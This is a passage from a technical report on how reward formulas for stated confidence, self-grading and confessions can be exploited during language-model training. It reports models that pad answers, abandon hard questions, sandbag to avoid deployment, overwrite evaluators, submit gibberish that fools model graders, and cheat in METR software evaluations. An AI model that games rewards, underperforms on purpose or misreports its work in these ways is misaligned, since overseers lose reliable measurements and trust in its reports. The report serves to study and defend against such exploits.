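A designer can also reduce the incentive to pad by changing the reward formula. Suppose the reward for a correct answer falls by b points over the full range of lengths, and the reward for a wrong answer rises by a points along the same curve. Padding then raises the expected reward when the probability of a correct answer, p, is below a/(a + b). With a = 10 and b = 1, this threshold is 0.91. Reducing a to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and a flat reward for wrong answers removes the incentive to pad. The model would then reason at length only where doing so raises p enough to outweigh the lower reward for a long correct answer. That is arguably what the designer wanted, but it gives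 the model less incentive to write long answers on problems where it hasn't yet learned to use the extra length.

The penalty for hitting the limit also discourages trying. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the limit. The attempt then earns at most 0.95p − 0.5, which is negative when p is below about 0.53, while filler that stops safely short of the limit earns about 0. The reward never favours failure if this risk is ignored, but it does for about half the range of p once the risk is included.

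The same penalty may explain a result that the padding calculation doesn't predict. Yeo and colleagues compared two rewards for correct answers, one falling from 6 to 5 as the answer gets longer and the other from 10 to 9, with the rewards for wrong answers unchanged. Responses were longer with the lower reward. They interpret this as a trained aversion to risk, because stopping early has a positive expected value only if the answer is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be correct under the lower reward, compared with 50 per cent under the higher one. But the model chooses between stopping and continuing, and for a fixed probability p of being correct, stopping early is the better choice only when p is above 0.91 under either reward. An answer that would have been long and correct loses 15 points by running out of room under the lower reward and 19 under the higher one, which would give the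 model more reason to stop early under the higher reward.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) later used the cosine reward to train a model for medical reasoning. The model's responses gradually became longer during training, which the paper describes as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but padding would also make them longer. One way to tell the two apart is to cut the reasoning off early, ask for an answer, and see whether accuracy drops.

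### Rewards for grading one's own work

A model that can recognise its own mistakes can fix them, and some developers train for this directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write a mathematical proof, analyse it and grade it. The grade was 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A second model, the verifier, also graded the proof and rated the quality of the analysis.

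Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Let s be the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the model's own grade, and m the rating of the analysis, each between 0 and 1. If the response has the required format, the reward is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

To apply the test, we set aside the middle grade for now and assume that every analysis is rated 1, with z as the model's own grade. A wrong proof gets its highest reward, 0.24, when the model grades it 0. A correct proof with that grade gets 0.76, so the reward passes. V(p) is 0.24 + 0.52p up to p = 0.5 and equal to p after that, so it rises throughout.

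The test implies that the self-assessment must not have a larger weight than the proof. If the weights were 0.4 for the proof and 0.6 for the self-assessment, a worthless proof graded 0 would earn 0.6, and the model would do best to write one whenever p was below 0.6.

Shao and colleagues say that the reward favours admitting errors over falsely claiming to be correct. This is true when the proof is known to be wrong, but the model has to grade its proof while still uncertain. The reward uses absolute distance, like the linear rule for confidence, so a model whose proof has a probability of p = 0.6 of being correct earns on average 0.60 by giving itself full marks, 0.576 by giving itself half marks and 0.552 by giving itself none. Its grade predicts the most likely verdict, and a user should not read it as a probability.

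The model may still be able to exploit m, the rating of the analysis, because describing a planted mistake is easier than finding a subtle one in a serious attempt. If the model cannot find the flaws in its serious proofs, the best it can do with them is claim full marks, which earns p on average. If it instead plants an obvious mistake and describes it accurately, it earns 0.24 for certain. Planting mistakes therefore earns more when p is below 0.24, even though the reward passed the test, because the model's choice of answer also changes how well it can assess that answer. Partial credit reduces the incentive, since a serious attempt that gets half marks earns 0.38 for the proof alone.

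The published results show no sign of planted mistakes. When the model made 32 separate attempts at each problem from an olympiad shortlist, revising each several times, the proofs it graded highest scored much better than the average attempt. On competition problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. With a large search over candidate proofs, it solved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, as judged by human experts. The model could still have planted mistakes on the hardest training problems, where the incentive would be strongest. A designer could check by having the model write proofs with and without the self-assessment and comparing the verifier's grades.

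Shao and colleagues had to close a different loophole in the verifier's reward. They first rewarded the verifier only for matching human experts' grades, so it could get full reward for the right grade while inventing faults in the proof. They then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier that was used in the reward, so the true improvement may be smaller.

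*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) makes checking a separate training task from answering. The model receives a question and a solution it wrote earlier, judges whether the solution is correct, and earns a reward if its judgement matches the reference mark. Because the solution is already fixed, the model cannot make the task easier by writing a worse one. The training data should include similar numbers of correct and wrong solutions, because if 90 per cent are wrong, a model that always answers "wrong" earns 90 per cent of the possible reward.

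### Rewards for admitting misbehaviour

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in late 2025 to report its own misconduct. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate model then judges the confession only on its honesty.

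The model receives one reward for its answer and another for its confession, and the confession reward never affects the answer reward. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps whatever the cheating earned and also gets the reward for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

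The separation prevents the model from having an incentive to misbehave so that it has something to confess. That incentive could arise if a designer added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, because a documented admission is easier to verify than a claim to have followed every instruction. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of honest admissions and 60 per cent of honest claims of compliance, and that a correct answer and an accepted confession are worth 1 point each. On average, a good-faith attempt with p = 0.3 would earn 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, while a deliberately botched answer with a full admission would earn 0.95.

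When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the confession does not affect the answer's reward, so admissions cannot make failure more rewarding. Ma and colleagues used the same fix for stated confidence, and it has the same weakness here, since training the confession can still change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the adapter cannot change the answers.

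The separation also means that confessing does not discourage cheating. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor models and acknowledges that it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

### When an honest admission earns more than a denial

The model that judges the confession can also be fooled, so the confession reward needs its own check. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task in which the model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest admission still earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy, since the model can point to exactly what it did.

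An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write sentences with a prescribed number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, for example "(12)", whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became less accurate at detecting violations in the answers during training. The same judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation.

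These violations were easy to explain once the model had pointed them out. For subtler misconduct, denial can earn more than admission. If the judge would catch a denial only 2 per cent of the time and misread an admission 10 per cent of the time, denial earns 0.98 on average and admission 0.90. To reverse this, the designer would have to deduct more than 4 points for a caught denial. Planting flaws in some training tasks could also help, because a judge given details of the flaw in advance will catch more denials and misread fewer admissions. It is uncertain how far honesty learned on planted flaws would carry over to other flaws.

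OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The experiments used relatively little data and computing power.

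Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it more often said that it had failed a specific objective and less often that it was unsure. In related work, according to *Split Personality Training*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

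Results apparently got worse on one evaluation, the one closest to the subject of this report. It tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted incorrect answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.

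The omission matters a lot to a designer worried about deliberately wrong answers. A model that writes "Unknown" with zero confidence has already admitted that its answer is wrong, so a confession that repeats this adds nothing. Barak and colleagues note that a model may confess honestly to what the developers ask about and stay silent on what they didn't think to ask. When requesting a confession, the designer should therefore ask explicitly whether the model had a better answer than the one it gave.

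## When the grader is mistaken

All the calculations so far assume that the grader's marks are correct. When the grader makes mistakes, the model learns to predict the grader's mark rather than whether the answer is correct.

### What the model learns to report

Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A correct answer that the grader recognises contributes (1 − b)p to the chance of a good mark, and a wrong answer that slips through contributes a(1 − p). The chance that the grader marks the answer correct is therefore

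q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p).

The expected reward is q · f(c) + (1 − q) · g(c), which is the earlier formula with q in place of p. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is then q. With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and p = 0.4, this is

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.44.

Suppose the grader marks a wrong answer correct with probability a = 10 per cent and a correct answer wrong with probability b = 5 per cent. A model whose answer has a 40 per cent chance of being correct then does best to claim 44 per cent. The best claim is 10 per cent for an answer that is certainly wrong and 95 per cent for one that is certainly correct. The model overstates its confidence when the true chance is below a/(a + b), here about 67 per cent, and understates it above that. A developer who measures calibration with the same grader will see no error, because the grader marks as correct 44 per cent of the answers for which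 the model claims 44 per cent.

If the errors are random and the designer knows both rates, the true probability is (q − a)/(1 − a − b). The designer can also correct the reward by replacing f with [(1 − a)f − b · g]/(1 − a − b) and g with [(1 − b)g − a · f]/(1 − a − b). On average, the model then earns what a perfect grader would have given it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed corrections for graders with fixed error rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that a correction using both rates becomes noisy as 1 − a − b shrinks.

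Random errors don't make a non-hackable reward exploitable as long as a + b is below 1, because q still rises with p. But they can make an existing exploit worse. With 1 point for a correct answer and a weight of 2 on the squared error, giving up earns more reward than trying when q is below 0.5. If the grader rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, this happens whenever p is below 0.58.

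Rewards for abstention are more sensitive to grader errors. Under the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.75, the model should answer only if q, the probability that the grader accepts its answer, is at least 0.75. If the grader rejects 30 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, q is never above 0.70, so the model maximises its expected reward by abstaining on every question, including those it is certain to get right.

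### Wrong answers that the grader reliably accepts

The damage is greater when the grader's errors depend on what the model writes. Suppose the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepts. Then p is 0 but q is 1, and the model scores best by reporting full confidence. That report is perfectly calibrated to the grader's marks, so the confidence term cannot reveal the error.

The confidence term may even strengthen the incentive to give a false answer that the grader accepts. Suppose the squared-error reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, and the grader accepts an honest attempt with probability 0.6. The honest attempt earns 0.36 on average, while a false answer that is certain to be accepted earns 1, a gap of 0.64. Under the 1-or-0 reward, the gap is only 0.4. The best average payoff is convex in the probability of acceptance, so it favours outcomes the model can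 predict with certainty. A non-hackable reward removes the incentive to seek certain failure, but the model can still gain by giving false answers that a faulty grader is certain to accept.

Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested this kind of error without a confidence reward. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over an honest answer.

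The model also has to produce the trigger by chance before training can reinforce it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) similarly argues that training reinforces a wrong reference answer only if the model can produce it. Wrong references harm the model's stated confidence either way. If the model never produces the wrong reference, the grader marks all its attempts wrong, and the model learns to report low confidence in answers that may be correct. If it does produce the wrong reference, it learns to be confident in a mistake.

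### How different graders fail

Exact matching compares the text of an answer with the reference, so it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". On questions with several acceptable phrasings, the model has to predict the expected wording as well as the fact. Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference is also wrong.

Mathematical checkers recognise some equivalent forms but still reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99 per cent of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but that they accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average. On a harder set, with answers from a strong model, they accepted 78 per cent. They rejected more correct answers from the strongest models than from weaker ones, so b can rise as training improves the model.

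Damani and colleagues found that such noise could be significant and destabilise training. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which they say allowed near-perfect checking, and chose 15,000 of moderate to high difficulty. This is a sensible precaution, but a checker can still misjudge numerical answers. Xin (2026) audited several checker configurations in *Where the Verifier Fails*, and according to Gupta and Joshi, one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

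Restricting the answers may also have a drawback. Damani and colleagues first trained one of their maths models to imitate written examples. On non-mathematical questions, this model often reached the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt raised its accuracy outside maths from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In the same audit, 61.9 per cent of these tests were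 defective and rejected the reference solution.

Model graders handle varied wording better, but they often accept wrong answers, and a model in training can learn to fool them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small grader, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. They then used it during training to judge answers that a mathematical checker had rejected. After about 450 steps, the model being trained had learned to submit a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. A grader that gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning did not have this problem, but the evidence from training covers only one such grader on one dataset.

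The table gives q for the example above and for three sets of measured error rates that Gupta and Joshi report. AceMath-7B-RM is a model trained to score mathematical answers.

| Grader | a | b | Best report at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
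| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The last row is an exception to the rule that model graders accept too many answers, so a designer should measure the grader in use. The rates are also averages, so they may not show that errors are concentrated in one type of answer. If a checker fails mainly on answers written as intervals, the model can learn to report low confidence in correct intervals and accurate confidence in other answers.

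A grader can also return a probability, u, that the answer is correct, and the reward can then be u · f(c) + (1 − u) · g(c). If the grader is calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores, the best report is again p. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for graders of this kind, and notes that they have to stay calibrated as the model changes. Language models used as judges are badly overconfident by default, so u needs its own calibration check.

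### Reward models that prefer confident wording

For open-ended tasks with no reference answer, developers often use a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that these models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of the quality of the response.

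They took pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which one response is labelled better than the other, and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They compared identical responses with different scores, and also gave the worse response the high score and the better response the low one. The table gives their counts as percentages for two models. ArmoRM is a dedicated reward model, while Tulu 2 DPO is a chat model that can also serve as a reward model because of how it was trained.

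| How often the model prefers | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The worse response, with no confidence stated | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| The worse response, when it has the higher confidence | 59.4% | 35.6% |
| High confidence, on two copies of the better response | 97.0% | 59.6% |
| High confidence, on two copies of the worse response | 87.4% | 59.0% |

Adding a number made ArmoRM prefer the worse response in most pairs. The effect on Tulu was much weaker, so the size of the bias evidently varies between models. In the earlier formula, the error rates now depend on c, and a model can improve its marks by claiming more confidence in the same answer.

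Leng and colleagues propose one correction that retrains the reward model on such pairs, so that it gives higher rewards for high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. On a set of school maths problems, this lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73.

Their other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the response, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average, m, of past scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

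r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

This removes the bias, but the formula is linear in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, as with the linear rule. If the expected score is below average, the best report is s = 0, which makes the reward exactly m, however bad the response is. A slight improvement then doesn't increase the reward, and a weight above 2 would reward the model for doing worse. Most prompts in their training didn't ask for confidence and used r directly, which probably protected quality.

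For a reward based on correctness, the simplest protection is to hide the stated confidence from the grader. Damani and colleagues did this when they used a language model to grade factual answers. They gave it the question, the reference and the extracted answer, but not the reasoning or the confidence.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Coding tasks offer more ways to fool a grader, because the model's output is a program that may run alongside the tests. In recent experiments, models rewarded for passing tests have learned to hard-code the expected outputs or to replace the testing function with one that checks nothing. If a model also had to state its confidence, it could truthfully say it was nearly certain that such a program would pass.

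Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could overwrite its evaluator. It failed at first and backed off for a time, but eventually overwrote the evaluator in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Such a return to hacking is most likely when honest work earns little reward. A confidence reward may make it more likely still, because an honest attempt at a hard task earns much less when the reward is 1 point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence than it does under the 1-or-0 reward.

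Weak tests don't always lead to this. In another study in the survey, gaps in a set of programming tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on separate problems, and the number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Apparently, the model could not learn a reliable way to exploit those gaps.

The problem also affects measurements of finished models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model sometimes cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer, and elsewhere it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

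The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, as METR usually counts it, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The same runs give results that differ more than twentyfold depending only on how cheating is treated. Also, METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects.

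This evaluation shows that a capable model can pass the tests without doing the task, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a confidence reward. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes an earlier METR finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to reward hack in 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts. At that rate, a small hand-checked sample could easily miss it.

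### Auditing the grader

A designer should read a random sample of the model's answers by hand, drawing separately from those the grader accepted and those it rejected. Suppose the grader accepted 4,000 of 10,000 answers. A reviewer reads 200 from each group and finds 30 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 10 correct answers among the rejected ones. Scaled up, that is 600 wrong answers accepted and 300 correct answers rejected, so about 3,700 of the 10,000 answers are correct and 6,300 are wrong. The error rates are then

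a = 600/6,300 ≈ 0.095 and b = 300/3,700 ≈ 0.081.

The raw shares, 15 per cent and 5 per cent, would have been misleading, and published figures can be too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5 per cent of rejected answers were correct. Calculating b, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, also requires knowing how many correct answers it accepted.

With only 10 errors found among the rejected answers, b could plausibly be between about 0.04 and 0.14. The designer should therefore check more answers where the result matters most, especially accepted answers with high stated confidence. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating 1 − a − b early. If it is zero or negative, more training will not help. They also found that wrong acceptances often do more damage than wrong rejections, even when 1 − a − b is the same.

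Some checks of the grader need no human judgement. Xin rewrites each reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so any rejection is an error. The rewrites may not resemble the model's own answers, however, so the rejection rate is not a direct estimate of b. To look for wrong acceptances, the designer can submit blank answers, lone symbols, gibberish and near misses. Huang and colleagues found that one grader often accepted such inputs, even though the model they trained against it had not exploited this. They suspect the model was too weak to do so.

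Neither check will find wrong reference answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) say that engineering can often fix checker faults and that wrong references are the more persistent problem. A reviewer should therefore work out some answers independently instead of only comparing the model's answer with the reference.

Finally, the designer should compare the model's stated confidence with the marks of a separate grader not used in training. If the model reports 95 per cent confidence on 100 answers and the training grader accepts 95 of them, calibration looks perfect. If the separate grader accepts only 60, either the model has learned to satisfy the training grader or the two graders apply different standards, and someone needs to read the 35 or more answers on which they disagree.

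This comparison has to continue during training, because the model's answers change. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which exposed the gibberish exploit. They had first checked GPT-4o against human judgements and found close agreement. That check is necessary because an answer can agree with a stronger grader and still be wrong, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

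Adding more model graders may help less than it seems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth only about two independent ones. Adding a different kind of grader is therefore more useful, such as a human reviewer alongside a model grader, or new tests by a different author alongside existing unit tests.

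## Recognising the exploit in a training run

A model doesn't always learn to give up when the reward gives credit for it, so a designer also has to recognise the exploit in the measurements from a run. Most of the evidence on what the exploit looks like comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained small models with thirteen reward formulas, including the 1-or-0 reward.

### The experiments

Qwen 2.5 was trained on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on the original and modified versions of HotpotQA. Qwen 3 was trained on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B only on the modified HotpotQA. Each update used 64 questions with eight responses to each. Qwen 2.5 received 500 updates, Qwen 3 received 150 or 200, and Gemma received 60.

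The researchers trained the two Qwen models with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization that doesn't divide rewards by their spread. Gemma was unstable under it, so they switched to a related method, DAPO, again without the division. At the end they sampled 16 responses to each test question, or two for Qwen 3 on DeepMath.

Most of the test questions are split into easy, medium and hard. In the modified HotpotQA, each question has two of its ten source texts removed. Easy questions lose two irrelevant texts, medium questions lose one relevant and one irrelevant text, and hard questions lose both relevant texts, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory. BigMath problems are split by how often another model solved them, and DeepMath problems by difficulty ratings from GPT-4o.

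### Total and selective hacking

The table gives Qwen 2.5's percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. The HotpotQA test set contains only questions that the dataset labels hard. As before, k is the weight on the squared error, and a correct answer earns 1 point.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.9 / 22.6 / 8.2 | 17.9 / 14.0 / 19.6 | 44.2 / 27.3 / 12.2 | 43.6 |
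| 1-or-0 | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Squared error or logarithm alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Squared error, k = 2 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness plus logarithm | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Squared error, k = 1 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
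| Correctness plus logarithm, weight 0.188, clipped | 95.0 / 74.3 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 95.1 / 74.6 / 31.7 | 33.1 / 22.6 / 29.2 | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

Total hacking is easy to see because accuracy falls to about zero. This happens on every dataset when the reward gives no points for correctness, and on DeepMath it also happens with the two hackable rewards that do give points for correctness.

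Selective hacking appears on the modified HotpotQA. Compared with the 1-or-0 reward, the reward with k = 2 reduces the number of correct answers by 16 per cent on easy questions, 45 per cent on medium ones and 54 per cent on hard ones. The logarithmic reward reduces it by 68, 85 and 90 per cent respectively.

Someone who compared the k = 2 model only with its own starting point could miss the damage. Its overall accuracy rose slightly during training, from 27.9 to 28.6 per cent, because gains on easy questions outweighed losses on the others. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking may go undetected for this reason. The damage was even harder to notice in Qwen 3, because training with k = 2 raised its accuracy on all three groups of questions. The loss is visible only in comparison with the 1-or-0 run, which reached 43.7 per cent overall, against 37.0 per cent with k = 2.

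The damaged models look better on measures of confidence. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.75 after training with k = 1, 0.89 with k = 2 and 0.97 with the logarithmic reward. In the same order, calibration error fell from 0.064 to 0.041 to 0.024, and accuracy fell from 41.7 to 28.6 to 9.5 per cent. Every abandoned question adds a certainly wrong answer with the lowest confidence, which improves both confidence measures. A sharp rise in AUROC alongside disappointing accuracy is therefore a warning sign.

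### What the model writes when it gives up

The earlier example, with six "Unknown" answers at confidence 0 and "Hog" at 60 and 70 per cent, comes from the final step of a run. Under the k = 2 formula, if "Hog" is correct, the two "Hog" attempts earn 0.68 and 0.82, the group's average is 0.19, and the update makes "Unknown" less likely. If "Hog" is wrong, they earn −0.72 and −0.98, the average is −0.21, and the update makes "Unknown" more likely.

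Tan and colleagues also asked two language models to judge whether Qwen 3 and Gemma had abstained. With the squared error alone, one judge classified 94 per cent of Qwen 3's answers on the modified HotpotQA as abstentions, mostly claims that the information was insufficient. On DeepMath it classified 99 per cent as abstentions, but almost none of them contained that claim. A search for one fixed phrase would therefore miss many abstentions.

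The judgements also give a rough estimate of how often the model would have been right if it had answered instead of abstaining. On hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 abstained 52.6 per cent of the time after training with k = 2, compared with 6.0 per cent after training with the 1-or-0 reward, and its accuracy was 7.5 points lower. If its other answers were as good as they were with the 1-or-0 reward, the additional abstentions replaced attempts with about a 16 per cent chance of success. The same calculation gives 38 per cent for medium questions. Both figures are below the break-even point of 50 per cent, as the theory predicts. The figure for easy questions is 56 per cent, but the model abstained on few of those.

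Gemma's results fit the theory less well. With k = 2, its accuracy was 60.8, 21.9 and 6.7 per cent on easy, medium and hard questions, compared with 63.5, 38.9 and 16.9 per cent with the 1-or-0 reward. The logarithmic reward has a higher break-even point and so should do more damage, but it did none. Gemma's runs were short, and Tan and colleagues give only one result for each reward, so chance may explain this.

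An alarm that counted only answers with a confidence of exactly 0 would also have missed one of Gemma's failures. After training with the squared error alone, Gemma's average confidence was 0.0545 and its mean squared error was 0.0030, which is 0.0545 squared. Since none of its answers were correct, it must have given the same confidence every time. That confidence corresponds to a reported "5" on the researchers' scale. The model had settled near the optimum of 0 without reaching it.

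### Which runs the theory predicts

For the squared-error rewards, a calculation from the published results separates the runs that failed from those that did not. The average reward is the accuracy minus k times the mean squared error of the confidence. A designer can take a model trained with k = 1, which gives it no incentive to fail, and calculate what its answers would have earned with k = 2. Giving up on every question earns about 0, so a clearly positive result means that honest attempts earn more than giving up.

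| Model and dataset | k = 1 model, scored with k = 2 | Accuracy, 1-or-0 (%) | Accuracy, k = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 0.363 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath | 0.313 | 45.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 0.178 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | 0.009 | 42.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | −0.005 | 43.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA | −0.006 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
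| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | −0.041 | 42.4 | 0.0 |

Accuracy held up in the three rows where honest attempts would have earned well above zero and fell in the other four. The low 1-or-0 figure for Qwen 3 on DeepMath has a separate cause, discussed below. Seven rows analysed after the fact are weak evidence for a general rule, but the calculation takes little effort and a designer can do it before trying a riskier reward.

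It doesn't explain what happened within each dataset. With k = 2, honest attempts would have earned −0.16 on the hard third of BigMath and −0.12 on the hard third of the modified HotpotQA. Qwen 2.5 therefore had more to gain by giving up on the maths problems, yet it kept trying them.

Average accuracy may partly hide whether a model is giving up on hard problems. An accuracy of 32 per cent could mean that the model solves every problem about a third of the time, or that it nearly always solves a third of them and nearly never solves the rest. In the second case, giving up on the problems it nearly never solves would barely change accuracy, but it would still produce very low confidence. The k = 2 model's average confidence on the hard third was 46 per cent, so it probably wasn't giving up on many of those problems.

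A more plausible explanation, though still conjecture, is that attempting a question is partly a general habit. Updates on easy problems strengthen the habit on hard ones too, unless the model can distinguish the hard ones in advance. Distinguishing them is probably easier when a source text is missing than in maths.

### Why DeepMath collapsed

On the easy third of DeepMath, the 1-or-0 model reached 53 per cent accuracy, slightly above the break-even point for k = 2. Accuracy on some of those questions must have been well above break-even, and at p = 0.9 an honest attempt earns 0.72 on average. The best policy was to keep answering those questions and abandon the rest. The model abandoned every question, so reward maximisation alone cannot explain the collapse, and the path of training probably matters.

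Low starting accuracy alone doesn't explain it either. The hard third of BigMath started at 8 per cent, below every group in DeepMath, and still improved.

Overconfidence at the start looks more important. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5's stated confidence on DeepMath averaged 92.7 per cent, but only 16.3 per cent of its answers were correct. The middle column below shows the average reward if every answer had stated 92.7 per cent confidence.

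| Reward | Average reward at the start | Final accuracy on DeepMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus logarithm, weight 0.188, clipped | −0.25 | 43.3 |
| Squared error, k = 1 | −0.56 | 40.6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −1.26 | 26.4 |
| Squared error, k = 2 | −1.28 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithm | −2.04 | 0.0 |

Final accuracy falls as the initial loss grows. The other non-hackable rewards, including 1-or-0, start between 0.16 and −0.91 by the same calculation and end with accuracy between 39 and 43 per cent.

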